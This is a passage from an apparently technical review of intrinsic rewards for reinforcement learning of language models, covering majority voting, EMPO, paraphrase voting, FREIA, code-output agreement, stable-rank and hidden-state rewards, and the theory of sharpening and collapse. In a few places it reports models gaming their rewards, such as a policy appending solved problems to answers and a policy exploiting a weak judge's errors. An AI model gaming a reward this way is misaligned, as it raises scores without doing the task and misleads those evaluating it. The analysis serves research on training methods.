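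Wang and colleagues conclude that a systematic error of this kind generally can't be identified without outside supervision. Their method deals only with the chance errors, by making more cautious updates on questions where the vote is unreliable. It matched or beat the strongest competing method in 24 of 30 settings.

### Grouping answers by meaning

Majority voting gives an answer that narrowly lost the vote the same reward as an answer that came up once. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) criticizes this loss of information, since the right answer to a hard problem may well be in the minority.

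*Right Question is Already Half the Answer* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) introduces Entropy Minimized Policy Optimization (EMPO), which uses a softer reward than majority voting. EMPO groups samples whose final answers mean the same thing, and rewards each sample with the fraction of all samples that are in its group. If the answers are 10, 10, 10, 10, 7, 7, 3 and 5, each 10 gets 0.5, each 7 gets 0.25, and the 3 and the 5 get 0.125 each. After GRPO's normalization, the advantages are about +0.96 for the 10s, −0.58 for the 7s, and −1.35 for the 3 and the 5. Majority voting would have given the 7s an advantage of −1, the same as the 3 and the 5.

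For the answers 7, 7, 3, 5, 9, 2, 4 and 8, the softer reward is 0.25 for each 7 and 0.125 for each of the others. Normalization turns these into +1.73 and −0.58, the same values as in majority voting.

EMPO also guards against such groups by filtering questions by the semantic entropy of their samples. This is ordinary entropy with p(c), the share of samples in each set of equivalent answers, in place of a token's probability. It is about 1.21 nats for the group with four tens and 1.91 for the scattered one. EMPO skips questions whose semantic entropy is above an upper threshold, because the answers are unreliable, or below a lower one, because the samples already mostly agree. An upper threshold below 1.91 nats would exclude the scattered group.

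EMPO's average reward over samples is Σ p(c)², the probability that two independent samples have the same meaning. Li and colleagues' sequence-probability reward has the same form, but for two samples that match word for word. EMPO therefore lets the model keep many ways of reaching an answer.

Zhang, Wu and colleagues kept the test questions out of training, which Zuo and colleagues did not. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 20,000 mathematics problems with their method, EMPO, and its average on five benchmarks rose from 30.7% to 48.1%. GRPO with true answers reached 46.8%. EMPO's lead came entirely from AMC, where it solved 26 of 40 problems and GRPO solved 23, so it is safer to call the two methods equal.

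For reasoning outside mathematics, they trained on 18,000 questions from fields such as physics and economics and tested on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice exam. With EMPO, Qwen2.5-7B rose from 32.1% to 50.1%, while GRPO with true answers reached 54.5%. But the untrained model scored 46.8% with five worked examples in its prompt, so most of the 18-point gain was available without training. Much of the gain may come from learning how to approach and format an answer. The 14B model is better evidence for EMPO because it reached 58.8%, compared with 51.4% for the untrained model with five examples.

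### Voting across paraphrases

A model may settle on a wrong answer because of how the question is worded. In *Co-rewarding*, a later version of a method called Co-Reward, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) try to catch such mistakes by asking each question in two ways. The model answers the original and a paraphrase several times each. The majority answer to each version becomes the label for the other, so a sample earns a reward only if it matches the model's most common answer to the other wording.

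Qwen3-8B-Base, trained on the MATH problems, scored 93.7% on GSM8K with this method and 89.8% with ordinary voting. On MATH500, it scored 81.2% and 79.8%. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct gained more than Qwen on MATH500, scoring 50.2% with this method and 46.8% with ordinary voting.

Much of the benefit on GSM8K came from having more questions. When Zhang, Zhu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B-Base on the originals and the paraphrases, using each version's own label, the model reached 93.5% on GSM8K. Swapping labels between the versions added 0.2 points on GSM8K and 1.0 on MATH500. With the Llama model, swapping added 2.2 points on MATH500 but lowered the GSM8K score by about one point.

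The method also relied on a much larger model, Qwen3-32B, to write the paraphrases, and a bad paraphrase can change the answer. Even a perfect paraphrase won't expose a misconception that the model applies however the question is worded. With a different training set, DAPO-14k, the paraphrase method scored 78.4% on MATH500, slightly below the 78.6% for ordinary voting. A variant that takes its votes from a slowly updated copy of the model scored 80.6%.

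### Rewarding the minority

Huang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Free Energy-Driven Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Advantage Shaping for Unsupervised Reasoning*, go further and sometimes reward minority answers more than the majority. Their algorithm, FREIA, computes a weight w for each distinct answer by squaring its share of the votes and rescaling so that the weights sum to 1. It then measures how decisive the vote was:

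C = 1 − H(w) / ln M

where M is the number of distinct answers. C is 1 if every sample agrees and 0 if the votes split evenly. The reward for a sample is

C × (1 if it matches the majority, otherwise 0) + (1 − C) × tanh(−ln w)

The first term rewards agreement. The second is larger for rarer answers and has more influence when the vote is close. (The function tanh keeps it below 1.)

Huang and colleagues work through a case where five samples give the same wrong answer and three give the right one. The wrong answer has a weight of 0.74 and the right one 0.26, and C is only 0.17. Each wrong sample gets a reward of 0.41 and each right one 0.72, so the update favours the right answer, whereas majority voting would have favoured the wrong one.

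The formula uses only the vote counts, so if the five had been right and the three wrong, the right samples would still have got 0.41 and the wrong ones 0.72. Voting works as a reward because majorities are right more often than not. If that holds for five-to-three votes, giving the minority the higher reward does more harm than good. FREIA reduces the damage with a second adjustment, which shrinks positive advantages when only a few samples have high rewards.

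In tests on six mathematics benchmarks, FREIA beat majority voting by about half a point on average. With DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, FREIA scored 45.9% and majority voting 45.4%, and one extra AMC problem accounts for most of the difference. The largest model tested had three billion parameters. FREIA may be a slightly better reward than majority voting, but these results don't establish that.

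### What a vote requires

All of these methods need a final answer that software can extract, a way to tell whether two answers are the same, and wrong answers that don't match each other. Mathematics benchmarks easily meet the first two requirements, because the model can put a number or formula in a box and a program can compare the boxed answers. He et al. note that many other tasks have no suitable rule for voting.

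In EMPO's experiments outside mathematics, simple text matching was not enough, so a language model with 1.5 billion parameters judged whether pairs of final answers were equivalent. An earlier attempt with a weaker model grouped answers badly, and the policy often exploited that model's mistakes. Zhang, Wu and colleagues also removed questions that asked for proofs or had long reference answers, so the choice of questions depended on reference answers even though the training rewards did not.

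### Comparing programs by what they do

Two correct programs may share almost no lines, so a vote on their text is useless. The usual solution is to run them on the same inputs and compare the outputs. FREIA does this for database queries, counting two queries as the same if they return the same results.

Launer and colleagues used majority voting as a reward for general programming. They ran each of the model's programs on a benchmark's test inputs, took the most common output for each input, and rewarded the programs that reproduced all of these outputs. This required no correct outputs. Qwen3-4B-Instruct rose from 30.8% to 36.8% on LiveCodeBench. When they trained on half of the problems, its score on the other half rose from 31.6% to about 34.5%, a difference within the margin of error. Voting among the untrained model's programs gave 41.2%.

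Launer and colleagues think training helped less in programming than in mathematics because the model's wrong programs often agreed. This seems plausible, since many programs could fail to handle the same special case and otherwise behave identically.

They used inputs from the benchmark, but a new programming task may come with none. In *Entropy-Regularized Rank-Masked Policy Optimization for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning in Code Generation*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) had the model write its own inputs from the problem statement, then scored each program by how often its output matched the most common one. Among programs that matched on every input, 44% of Qwen3-4B's and 52% of Qwen3-8B's still failed the benchmark's hidden tests. Over 91% of the programs that matched on at most half of the inputs failed.

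Xu and colleagues conclude that disagreement is better evidence that a program is wrong than agreement is that it is right. This difference partly reflects the base rate, since about 74% of all the programs were wrong. Full agreement roughly doubled the chance that a program was right, from 26% to 56% for Qwen3-4B, so it was informative but not reliable enough to serve as a label.

Directly rewarding agreement raised Qwen3-4B's score on LiveCodeBench only from 26.0% to 27.8%. Xu and colleagues then ignored the half of the programs in each group with the highest agreement and penalized programs in the other half, while limiting how far entropy could rise. The score reached 36.7%, higher than the 33.8% from training on the public tests with their correct outputs.

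### Comparing open-ended text

Summaries and essays have no final answer to compare. *Agreement in Representation Space for Open-Ended Self-Consistency* (2026) points out that equivalent responses can differ so much in wording and structure that exact matching fails. *Semantic Voting* (2025) replaces matching with similarity. An embedding model converts each response into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, a clustering step discards the outliers, and each remaining response's score is its average similarity to the others.

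Embedding similarity gives every response a score, but similar responses don't always give the same answer. An embedding model may place "the court upheld the ban" and "the court overturned the ban" close together because they share a subject and most of their words, although only one can be true. On questions where people disagree, even a perfect test of whether responses give the same answer would only identify the model's most common opinion.

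## What do geometric rewards measure?

Geometric rewards are computed from a model's internal activations instead of its words or probabilities. They don't need a final answer to compare, so in principle they can score an essay as easily as a calculation. The two main examples are SR-GRPO, which rewards a response whose activations spread out in many directions, and Latent-GRPO, which rewards a response whose activations are close to those of the other responses in its group.

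### Hidden states and stable rank

Each layer of a language model computes a hidden state for every token, and the last layer's hidden state determines the probabilities for the next token. In Qwen3-0.6B, each hidden state is a list of 1,024 numbers, which can be pictured as an arrow in a space with 1,024 dimensions. A 200-token response produces 200 arrows at each layer. These arrows may point in roughly the same direction or fan out.

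In *SR-GRPO*, Tang and Yang (2025) measure this with a quantity called stable rank. They stack the last layer's hidden states into a matrix, with one row per token, and take its singular values σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ σ₃ ≥ …. Each singular value corresponds to one of a set of perpendicular directions, and its square is the sum of the tokens' squared components along that direction. The first direction has the largest sum.

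stable rank = (σ₁² + σ₂² + σ₃² + …) / σ₁²

Singular values of 3, 2 and 1 give 14/9, or about 1.56. Values of 2, 2 and 2 give 3, because no direction dominates. Values of 10, 1 and 1 give only 1.02. The minimum is 1, which occurs when all the arrows lie along a single line.

Stable rank is therefore one divided by the largest direction's share of the total. It doesn't depend on how the rest is divided, so one value of 2 followed by eight values of 1 also gives 3.

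Tang and Yang expected good responses to have a higher stable rank, because earlier research had linked poor text to hidden states confined to a narrow cone. In an example that fits this well, a model asked about the size of image files starts sensibly and then repeats "Image >" over and over. Repeated tokens tend to produce similar arrows, which add to the largest direction and lower the stable rank.

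### Why the scorer is frozen

In SR-GRPO, the policy generates eight responses to each prompt. A frozen copy of the starting model then processes each one, and the reward is the stable rank of the copy's hidden states.

Training changes the policy's hidden states. If the policy scored its own responses, the same text could get a different score from one step to the next, and the average reward could rise even if the responses stayed the same. When a frozen copy of the starting model does the scoring, the reward depends only on the text. This copy needs almost no extra memory, because Tang and Yang train a small set of add-on weights and switch them off to recover the starting model.

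Freezing the scorer doesn't stop the policy from producing text that scores well for the wrong reasons, such as the solved problems that Zhao and colleagues' policy appended to its answers. SR-GRPO also guards against this by penalizing drift from the starting model. The paper gives the penalty's strength, β, as 0.01 in the main text but 0.04 in an appendix.

### Results in mathematics, science and chat

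Tang and Yang trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct for 400 steps on general-purpose prompts. For comparison, they trained it with a reward model and with a perplexity reward, which measures confidence using the probability of the response. The chat score is an Elo rating on WildBench, a set of open-ended requests, with OpenAI's GPT-4o mini as the judge.

| Benchmark | Starting model | Reward model | Perplexity reward | SR-GRPO |
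|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | 19.0 | 15.7 | 18.7 | 21.2 |
| MMLU-redux | 47.7 | 47.2 | 47.6 | 47.7 |
| STEM average | 33.3 | 31.4 | 33.1 | 34.5 |
| MATH500 | 48.0 | 50.4 | 48.4 | 52.4 |
| AIME 2025 | 3.3 | 3.3 | 10.0 | 13.3 |
| OlympiadBench | 25.5 | 25.6 | 25.6 | 26.4 |
| AMC 2023 | 35.0 | 30.0 | 32.5 | 37.5 |
| Math average | 28.0 | 27.3 | 29.1 | 32.4 |
| Chat (Elo) | 1036.2 | 1043.3 | 1040.9 | 1062.4 |

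The paper's abstract reports improvements of 10% on STEM and 19% on mathematics. Those figures match the comparison with training on the reward model, which made the model slightly worse on both. Compared with the starting model, the relative gains are about 4% and 16%.

More than half of the mathematics gain comes from AIME, where the model went from solving one of 30 problems to four. The average score on the other three benchmarks rose from 36.2% to 38.8%. The whole STEM gain comes from GPQA, where both scores are below the 25% expected from guessing, so the gain may have little to do with scientific knowledge.

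A geometric reward raised a second model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, from 58.5% to 64.7% in mathematics. But the perplexity reward also raised it, to 63.8%, and every reward Tang and Yang tried added at least 11 points on OlympiadBench, so most of that improvement evidently doesn't depend on geometry.

The chat result is more interesting because the reward model gained only 7 Elo points, compared with 26 for SR-GRPO, even though it had the advantage of preference data. On the usual Elo scale, 26 points corresponds to winning about 54% of comparisons, so if the judge is right, the improvement in general response quality is real but small. Stable rank cannot represent individual values, because it gives a response the same score whoever asked for it.

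### Predicting which response is better

Tang and Yang also tested stable rank without any training on RewardBench, a benchmark of 2,985 pairs of responses, each with a label for the better one. They picked the response with the higher stable rank and counted how often it matched the label. The last row of the table gives the result of instead prompting Qwen3-8B to score each response from 1 to 5.

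| Method and model | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Code | Math | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable rank, Qwen3-0.6B | 55.07 | 72.87 | 56.44 | 79.26 | 71.14 | 66.96 |
| Stable rank, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 87.28 | 85.70 | 66.54 | 73.78 | 66.44 | 75.95 |
| Stable rank, Phi-3.5-mini-instruct | 65.35 | 84.60 | 61.82 | 88.01 | 54.59 | 70.87 |
| Stable rank, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 70.63 | 76.50 | 43.90 | 75.81 | 74.94 | 68.36 |
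| Stable rank, Qwen3-8B | 87.22 | 84.01 | 76.20 | 88.41 | 84.34 | 84.04 |
| Prompted scores, Qwen3-8B | 80.54 | 81.44 | 87.43 | 86.19 | 82.89 | 83.70 |

Stable rank's overall accuracy of 84.04% is impressive for a formula that uses no training and no instructions. With Qwen3-8B, it slightly beats prompting the model for scores in every category except safety, where it trails by 11 points. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, stable rank's safety accuracy is 43.90%, which is worse than chance, while prompting gets 64.10%.

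Safety is the category closest to ethics, and the one where a good response depends most on what the user is asking for. Some requests call for a refusal and others only look dangerous. A model can be prompted to judge whether a response is appropriate, but stable rank has no term for harm. Cutting the input to its first 128 tokens left Qwen3-8B's safety accuracy almost unchanged, at 76.37%. Tang and Yang take this to mean that the quality of a refusal is settled early. The result would also be expected if the score mostly depends on whether a response opens with a refusal.

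The comparisons with prompting on smaller models make stable rank look better than it should. Prompting Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct for scores gets 37.15%, well below chance, probably because ties and unreadable answers count as mistakes. When Tang and Yang had a model compare two responses directly, they asked twice with the order swapped and counted the model as correct only if it picked the right response both times. Random guessing would achieve this 25% of the time. Stable rank almost never ties, so its chance baseline is 50%.

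Stable rank can also be used to choose among a model's own attempts at a problem. Picking the sample with the highest stable rank out of 16 beat picking one at random for all four models tested. The abstract reports an average gain of 11.3 percentage points over ordinary decoding, but the scores in the paper imply gains of about 3 to 6 points per model. Tang and Yang didn't compare this method with a majority vote over the same 16 samples, the natural alternative in mathematics.

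### Form or content?

To find out what stable rank measures, Tang and Yang computed its rank correlation with 37 properties of the RewardBench responses. A correlation of 1 means that stable rank and the property put the responses in the same order, −1 means that they put them in opposite orders, and 0 means that there is no tendency either way.

| Property of the response | Rank correlation with stable rank |
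|---|---|
| Number of sentences | −0.368 |
| Unevenness of the links between neighbouring sentences | −0.356 |
| Steady relevance to the prompt | 0.316 |
| Each sentence building on the one before | 0.313 |
| Number of tokens | −0.294 |
| Use of headers | −0.276 |
| Variety of vocabulary | 0.238 |
| Resistance to file compression | 0.233 |

Tang and Yang conclude that stable rank favours coherent and information-dense writing, but the correlations support a weaker claim. The strongest is with the number of sentences, and some of the others may partly reflect length. For example, short texts repeat fewer words, so their vocabulary is more varied. The correlation with vocabulary variety falls from 0.238 to 0.139 when the measure reduces this bias. The coherence measures only compare how similar sentences are, measured with a small embedding model, so a smoothly written falsehood could score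 well on all of them.

Their interpretation of connecting words is also weakly supported. They suggest that a few well-placed uses of "because" raise stable rank but that overuse doesn't. Their evidence is that causal words have an ordinary correlation of 0.139 with stable rank but a rank correlation of −0.002. A handful of extreme responses could produce the same gap between the two correlations.

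In one of their examples, two responses work out where two cyclists will meet. The cyclists start 45 miles apart and ride towards each other at 18 and 12 miles per hour, so they meet after 1.5 hours, 27 miles from the first city. Both responses calculate this distance correctly, so their stable ranks differ because of style. The response with the higher stable rank stops after the calculation, and the other goes on to consider alternative approaches.

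But style can't easily account for an accuracy of 84% in mathematics and 88% in code, unless the better responses in those categories also tend to be better written. A fair test would vary style and content separately. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) describes RM-Bench, a benchmark that does this by rewriting every good and bad response in three styles: short, detailed, and detailed with formatting. A score that tracks content should be higher for the good response even when the bad one has the more elaborate style. For stable rank, it would be especially informative to test the reverse case, where the wrong answer is short and the right one is long.

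The theory that good responses use more dimensions also has a problem, because different ways of counting dimensions can give opposite results. Effective rank, another way of counting them, is the exponential of the entropy of the singular values after rescaling them to sum to 1. It usually rises and falls with stable rank. But singular values of 2, 2 and 0 have a stable rank and an effective rank of 2, while values of 3, 2 and 2 have a lower stable rank, 1.89, and a higher effective rank, 2.94.

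On RewardBench mathematics, effective rank picked the better response only 12.75% of the time with Qwen3-8B. Choosing the response with the lower effective rank would therefore have been right about 87% of the time, slightly more often than stable rank. A measure unrelated to quality would score about 50%, so effective rank was informative here, although Tang and Yang think it is less suited to capturing quality. Since the better solutions usually had lower effective rank, stable rank's success in mathematics can't be explained simply by better solutions spreading over more dimensions.

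Accuracy also depends heavily on the choice of layer. Stable rank from the early and middle layers was near chance, so the signal appears only towards the end of the network. For Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which has 28 layers, the paper reports 95–98% accuracy in mathematics at layer 27 but 66.44% in its main results. Either moving by one layer lowers accuracy by about 30 points, or the two figures conflict.

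Yusupov, Antipina and colleagues (2025), in *Geometric Metrics and LLMs*, tested eight geometric measures on text from eight language models. One of them, the share of variance in the top singular values, is close to the inverse of stable rank. After they corrected for length, none of the measures worked as a general guide to text quality. On human-written text, the choice of reading model accounted for 88–97% of the variation. These results are only indirect evidence about stable rank, because they averaged over all layers and so may have diluted a signal that exists only in the last few layers. They also found that the measure closest to stable rank was among the least affected by length. Still, the dependence on the reading model fits the RewardBench results, where safety accuracy ranged from 43.90% to 76.20% on the same responses.

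Hidden states may still contain information about preferences. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) reports that the similarity of hidden states in the deeper layers tracks human preference labels. But it uses them to supplement a reward model trained on preference data. That model can learn which features matter, whereas stable rank is a single fixed summary of the hidden states.

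### Rewarding the centre of the group

Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Silence the Judge*, compare responses with one another. Their method, Latent-GRPO, shares its name with a separate *Latent-GRPO* (2026), which trains models to reason in hidden states instead of words. For each prompt, it works as follows:

1. The policy writes eight responses, and the method takes the last layer's hidden state at the final token of each.
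2. It rescales these eight arrows to the same length and averages them to find a centre.
3. It measures each response's distance d from the centre and gives the response a weight of exp(−d²/2σ²), where σ is the standard deviation of the distances. It then recomputes the centre with these weights, and repeats this up to five times.
4. The closest response gets a reward of 1, the farthest gets 0, and the rest fall in between.

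The weights keep outliers from pulling the centre towards them. Suppose three responses are 0.2 from the centre and a fourth is 1.0 away. The standard deviation of these distances is about 0.35, and the fourth response's share of the total weight drops from 25% to under 1%. Qwen3-4B scored 82.34% on GSM8K with this reweighting, compared with 77.89% with a plain average.

Latent-GRPO is a kind of majority voting over the responses' final hidden states. If most responses make the same mistake and their final hidden states are similar, the centre will lie among them and any correct responses will be outliers. The reweighting makes this worse, because it treats a correct minority as noise.

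Unlike a vote, the method needs no software to extract an answer, and it ranks responses even when their answers all agree. If all eight answers are identical, it still rewards whichever response is nearest the centre, and GRPO's normalization magnifies the differences in distance, however small. Those differences could reflect the wording of the last sentence as easily as the quality of the reasoning.

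The evidence for the idea comes largely from cases where a vote would also succeed. Zhang and colleagues sampled 1,000 responses to a GSM8K question and had GPT-4o mark them. The 913 correct responses were at an average distance of 0.249 from the centre, and the 34 incorrect ones at 1.029. Since over 90% of the responses were correct, the centre was almost certain to be near them. A question that the model usually gets wrong would be a much better test. Zhang and colleagues also report a rank correlation of 0.927 between distance and GPT-4o's scores, but this is their highest value and comes from a single group of eight.

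### Odd numbers

Zhang and colleagues compared their reward with two others, GPT-4o's judgment of each response and a program's check of each answer against the correct answer. The table gives accuracy after training.

| Dataset | Model | GPT-4o as judge | Checker with true answers | Latent-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Qwen3-0.6B | 53.52 | 58.41 | 61.25 |
| GSM8K | Qwen3-1.7B | 64.20 | 71.55 | 73.88 |
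| GSM8K | Qwen3-4B | 72.12 | 79.87 | 82.34 |
| MATH | Qwen3-0.6B | 52.94 | 55.63 | 58.47 |
| MATH | Qwen3-1.7B | 65.77 | 42.14 | 78.51 |
| MATH | Qwen3-4B | 77.44 | 62.63 | 77.53 |
| Open-Platypus | Qwen3-0.6B | 34.45 | – | 40.56 |
| Open-Platypus | Qwen3-1.7B | 56.69 | – | 64.82 |
| Open-Platypus | Qwen3-4B | 65.21 | – | 78.06 |

Latent-GRPO comes first in every row, but several of the MATH results are hard to believe. The 1.7B model beats the 4B model when trained with Latent-GRPO, but scores 13 points below the 0.6B model when trained with the checker. Training on true answers usually does about as well as training on an intrinsic reward, or a little better, so the checker's 36-point deficit to Latent-GRPO suggests that something went wrong with the baseline.

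The comparison also lacks the starting models' scores. A second experiment, which trained on a mixture of datasets, includes them. In that experiment, the starting 1.7B model scores 93.4% on MATH-500, a subset of the benchmark on which the trained model supposedly reached 78.51%. Different test settings could explain the gap, but then they may also explain much of the difference between the rewards.

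The gains were smaller in that second experiment. The 4B model's average score over five benchmarks rose from 78.54% to 81.92% and the 1.7B model's from 59.12% to 61.60%, while the 0.6B model's fell from 39.54% to 37.24%. Most of the 4B model's improvement was on two tests of general knowledge and reasoning. Its three mathematics scores each rose by about one point or less. The 0.6B model lost more than ten points on MATH-500.

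Zhang and colleagues also report that training with their method, Latent-GRPO, is about twice as fast as training with rewards from GPT-4o. They had limited GPT-4o to two queries per second, and the checker took about as long as Latent-GRPO, so the speed comes from not waiting for an outside service. A majority vote would have the same advantage, but they didn't include one in these comparisons, so we can't tell from these results whether using hidden states improves on counting answers.

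### Evidence from other groups

As of early December 2026, neither SR-GRPO nor Latent-GRPO appears to have an independent replication. Two later papers test related ideas.

In *Right Makes Might*, Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) tested whether correct responses cluster. They sampled ten responses from Qwen3-4B to each of 1,000 mathematics problems and compared the last layer's hidden states at several positions. Just before the model writes its boxed answer, the hidden states of two correct responses were more alike than those of other pairs. At the final token, where Latent-GRPO measures, the groups overlapped and Wang and colleagues found no useful structure.

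They then added a small training term alongside a reward for correct answers. The term pulls hidden states together just before the boxed answer. Without it, the average on four competition benchmarks was 41.74%. Pulling only the correct responses together raised the average to 49.68%. Pulling all responses together raised it only to 42.61%, less than pushing them all apart did (45.25%). Unlike Latent-GRPO, this experiment adjusts hidden states directly and uses a checker throughout. But in this setting, similarity helped most when labels had already identified the correct responses, and an unsupervised reward has no such labels.

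*SpeCal* (Tang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses geometry to adjust other intrinsic rewards instead of replacing them. It represents each of a prompt's eight responses as a single vector and measures how the vectors spread out. A prompt gets more weight when its vectors spread widely across a moderate number of dimensions. A response gets more weight when it differs from the group's average in directions along which the other seven also vary.

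Applying this method to majority voting on Qwen3-8B-Base raised the average on six mathematics benchmarks from 42.7% to 45.6%, close to the 46.7% from training on true answers. Other settings gave between 44.1% and 45.6%, so the reported gain is at the top of the range. Applying the method to each of three confidence rewards also added at least two points.

Tang and colleagues reject the assumption that a higher effective rank is always better. If the rank is too low, the responses may be nearly identical, and if it is too high, they may have little in common. Their method measures the spread between responses, while SR-GRPO measures the spread between tokens within one response, so the finding doesn't contradict SR-GRPO. But it suggests that geometry may be more useful for deciding how much to trust a vote than for deciding which response is good. Tang and colleagues compared their method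 with six other unsupervised rewards, but not with SR-GRPO or Latent-GRPO.

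## What does training on these rewards do to a model's answers?

Training on an intrinsic reward mainly moves probability onto responses the model already favoured, whether or not they are right. This effect is called sharpening. Accuracy often rises at first, but with enough training on enough problems, the model usually collapses, meaning that the reward keeps rising while real performance falls.

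Huang, Block and colleagues described sharpening in *Self-Improvement in Language Models* (2024), before most of these rewards existed. They define it as any process that tilts a model towards responses it scores highly itself. They accept that sharpening can't create information the model lacks, and explain its benefits in terms of computation. Calculating the probability of a given response is easy, but finding the most probable response is NP-hard in the worst case, meaning that no known method does it efficiently in every case. Ordinary sampling may therefore rarely produce the response the model would score highest, and training makes that response more likely.

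This helps only if the highest-scoring responses are good and the model produces them often enough. If a good response has a probability of 1 in 10,000, a batch of 16 samples will almost never include it. Huang and colleagues call this second requirement coverage and prove limits on sharpening that depend on it. Deliberately exploring unusual responses can overcome some of these limits.

### How one answer takes over

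He and colleagues work out what happens with a majority-vote reward. They start from the usual objective, which is the expected reward minus β times the KL divergence from a reference model. The policy that maximizes it multiplies the reference probability of each response by e^(reward/β), then rescales the results to sum to 1. A response that ends in the majority answer has a reward of 1, so its factor is e^(1/β). Every other response has a factor of 1. If p is the total probability of responses that end in the majority answer, then

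new p = p·e^(1/β) / (p·e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

The odds of the majority answer grow by a factor of e^(1/β), whether or not that answer is correct. When β is 1, the factor is about 2.72, so one fully optimized step raises a majority answer's probability from 40% to 64%. If each new policy then becomes the reference for the next step, the probability rises to 83% and then 93%.

Responses that share an answer keep their relative probabilities, so in principle training on majority votes reduces the variety of answers but not the variety of ways to reach them. For example, if the model reached the majority answer by algebra three times as often as by trial and error before training, it still does so when that answer has 93% of the probability.

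The example depends on updating the reference at every step. If the starting model remained the reference, the answer's probability would stop at 64%. But penalties in practice are usually far weaker than β = 1. With the β of 0.04 in *DeepSeekMath*, a single optimized step would multiply the odds by about 72 billion, so an answer that started at 40% would reach nearly 100% with either reference. The default experiments by He and colleagues use no penalty at all, so the formula is a better guide to the direction of their training than to its speed.

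### The convergence theorem

A real training step covers only part of the distance to the new p. He and colleagues prove that p still converges to 1 geometrically, meaning that the remaining gap eventually shrinks by at least a constant factor per step. The theorem has two assumptions:

1. The majority answer stays the same throughout training.
2. Its share rises at every step.

*Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) had already stated a similar result, in which the probability of the most likely response converges to 1. If that response is wrong, the outcome is reward hacking, meaning a higher reward without better performance on the task.

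The second assumption is too weak as worded. A share that goes from 40% to 45%, 47.5%, 48.75% and so on rises at every step but never passes 50%. The proof in the appendix makes the stronger assumption that each step covers at least some fixed fraction of the distance to the optimum. The theorem's stated rate also requires every step to cover the whole distance. With β = 1, the remaining gap would then eventually shrink by about 63% per step, compared with about 6% if each step covered a tenth of the distance.

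He et al. tested the first assumption by training on each of four MATH-500 problems separately, with 1,024 samples per step. The majority answer never changed, but its share of the samples rose from between 7% and 15% to at least 98.5% after 50 steps.

These conditions are easier than those of ordinary training. The paper's default is eight samples, and if the two leading answers have probabilities of 40% and 35%, the second will often win a vote among eight. The update then reinforces that answer, so chance early in training could decide which answer becomes dominant. The model also trains on only one problem at a time here, so learning from other problems can't change its majority answer.

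### From votes to confidence

He and colleagues extend the argument to confidence rewards using a condition they call reward-confidence monotonicity, which means that a more probable response always gets a higher reward. Each update then makes the more probable response even more likely relative to the less probable one. For example, with sequence log-probability as the reward and β = 1, an optimized step squares every response's probability and rescales the results so they sum to 1. Probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 become 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02.

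He and colleagues describe this extension as a proof sketch, and the condition doesn't hold for every reward. Suppose response A starts with a token of probability 0.6 and continues with one of two equally likely tokens, for a total probability of 0.3. Response B starts with a token of probability 0.25 and continues with a token that is certain. A is more probable, but B has lower token entropy, so an entropy reward scores B higher. They also note that self-certainty violates the condition and needs a separate analysis.

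He and colleagues claim in their abstract that all intrinsic methods converge towards sharpening, but their full proof covers only majority voting. Their case for other rewards rests more on experiments. They also exclude general self-rewarding methods, such as those in which a model grades its own responses in writing.

### Higher accuracy from the same answers

Sharpening can raise accuracy a lot without changing the model's most common answer to any problem. For example, a model might be tested on ten problems. On six of them, the right answer is its most common one, with a probability of 40%. On the other four, the right answer has a probability of 20% and a wrong answer is more common. If the model samples one answer per problem, its average accuracy is 32%. After complete sharpening, it always gives its most common answer, so it gets the first six problems right and the other four wrong,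 for an accuracy of 60%.

He and colleagues looked for this pattern by training Qwen3-1.7B-Base on each of 25 MATH500 problems separately, using average log-probability as the reward. Each run lasted 100 epochs, with eight samples at a time. They tracked the model's greedy answer, which it gives when it always picks the most likely next token. Training changed whether this answer was correct on only three problems, two from wrong to right and one from right to wrong. On the other 22, the model became more certain of an answer that was already right or already wrong.

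The result depended mainly on whether the highest-reward sample was usually correct. That sample was usually correct on the two problems that improved, even though the greedy answer was initially wrong. This fits Huang and colleagues' explanation, because choosing the most likely token at each step can miss a response that is more probable as a whole.

After training, some of Zuo and colleagues' models were more accurate than their own initial majority votes. Training must therefore have changed some of the majority answers, which sharpening on each problem can't do by itself.

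### Learning from other problems

One explanation is that training on one problem changes the model's answers to others. He et al. trained on six problems, one at a time, where the highest-reward sample was usually wrong. After training, each model correctly answered two problems that it hadn't trained on and had previously gotten wrong.

The two test problems were the ones that had improved in the earlier experiment, so He and colleagues already knew that sharpening could correct them. The experiment therefore shows that sharpening can carry over from one problem to another, even when the first answer is wrong, but not how often this helps. A problem on which the model was confidently wrong would have been a useful comparison.

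*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* tested Qwen3-4B-Base on the 134 hardest MATH-500 problems before and after 20 steps of majority-vote training on other problems. Before training, the model's majority answer was wrong on 66 of the 134. After training, it was right on 13 of those 66, about three times as many as chance differences between samples would produce. Only 4.4% of the majority answers that were initially correct became wrong.

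The paper's explanation is that a training step combines the updates from many problems into a single change to the model's weights. In batches of 64 to 128 problems, a problem's own update accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that problem. One wrong label therefore does little damage, but many wrong labels can do a lot if they push the model in the same direction. The sum of 256 equal-sized errors is about 16 times as large as one error if their directions are unrelated, and 256 times as large if their directions are the same.

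Researchers took rewards based on true answers and reversed about 20% of them at random, which barely changed the expected direction of the update. When they instead reversed the same share by targeting the longest correct responses and the shortest incorrect ones, the update's cosine similarity with the correct direction fell to 0.29, where 1 means the same direction. Majority voting's errors behaved like random ones, and its update had a similarity of 0.997. Self-certainty's similarity was only 0.90, which makes sense because it favours the same kind of response on every problem.

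Training on true answers still produced a better model. Majority-vote accuracy on all of MATH-500 rose from 74.7% to 77.2% after training on votes, compared with 84.5% after training on true answers. The runs were too short to test whether the errors keep canceling out later in training.

### The rise and fall

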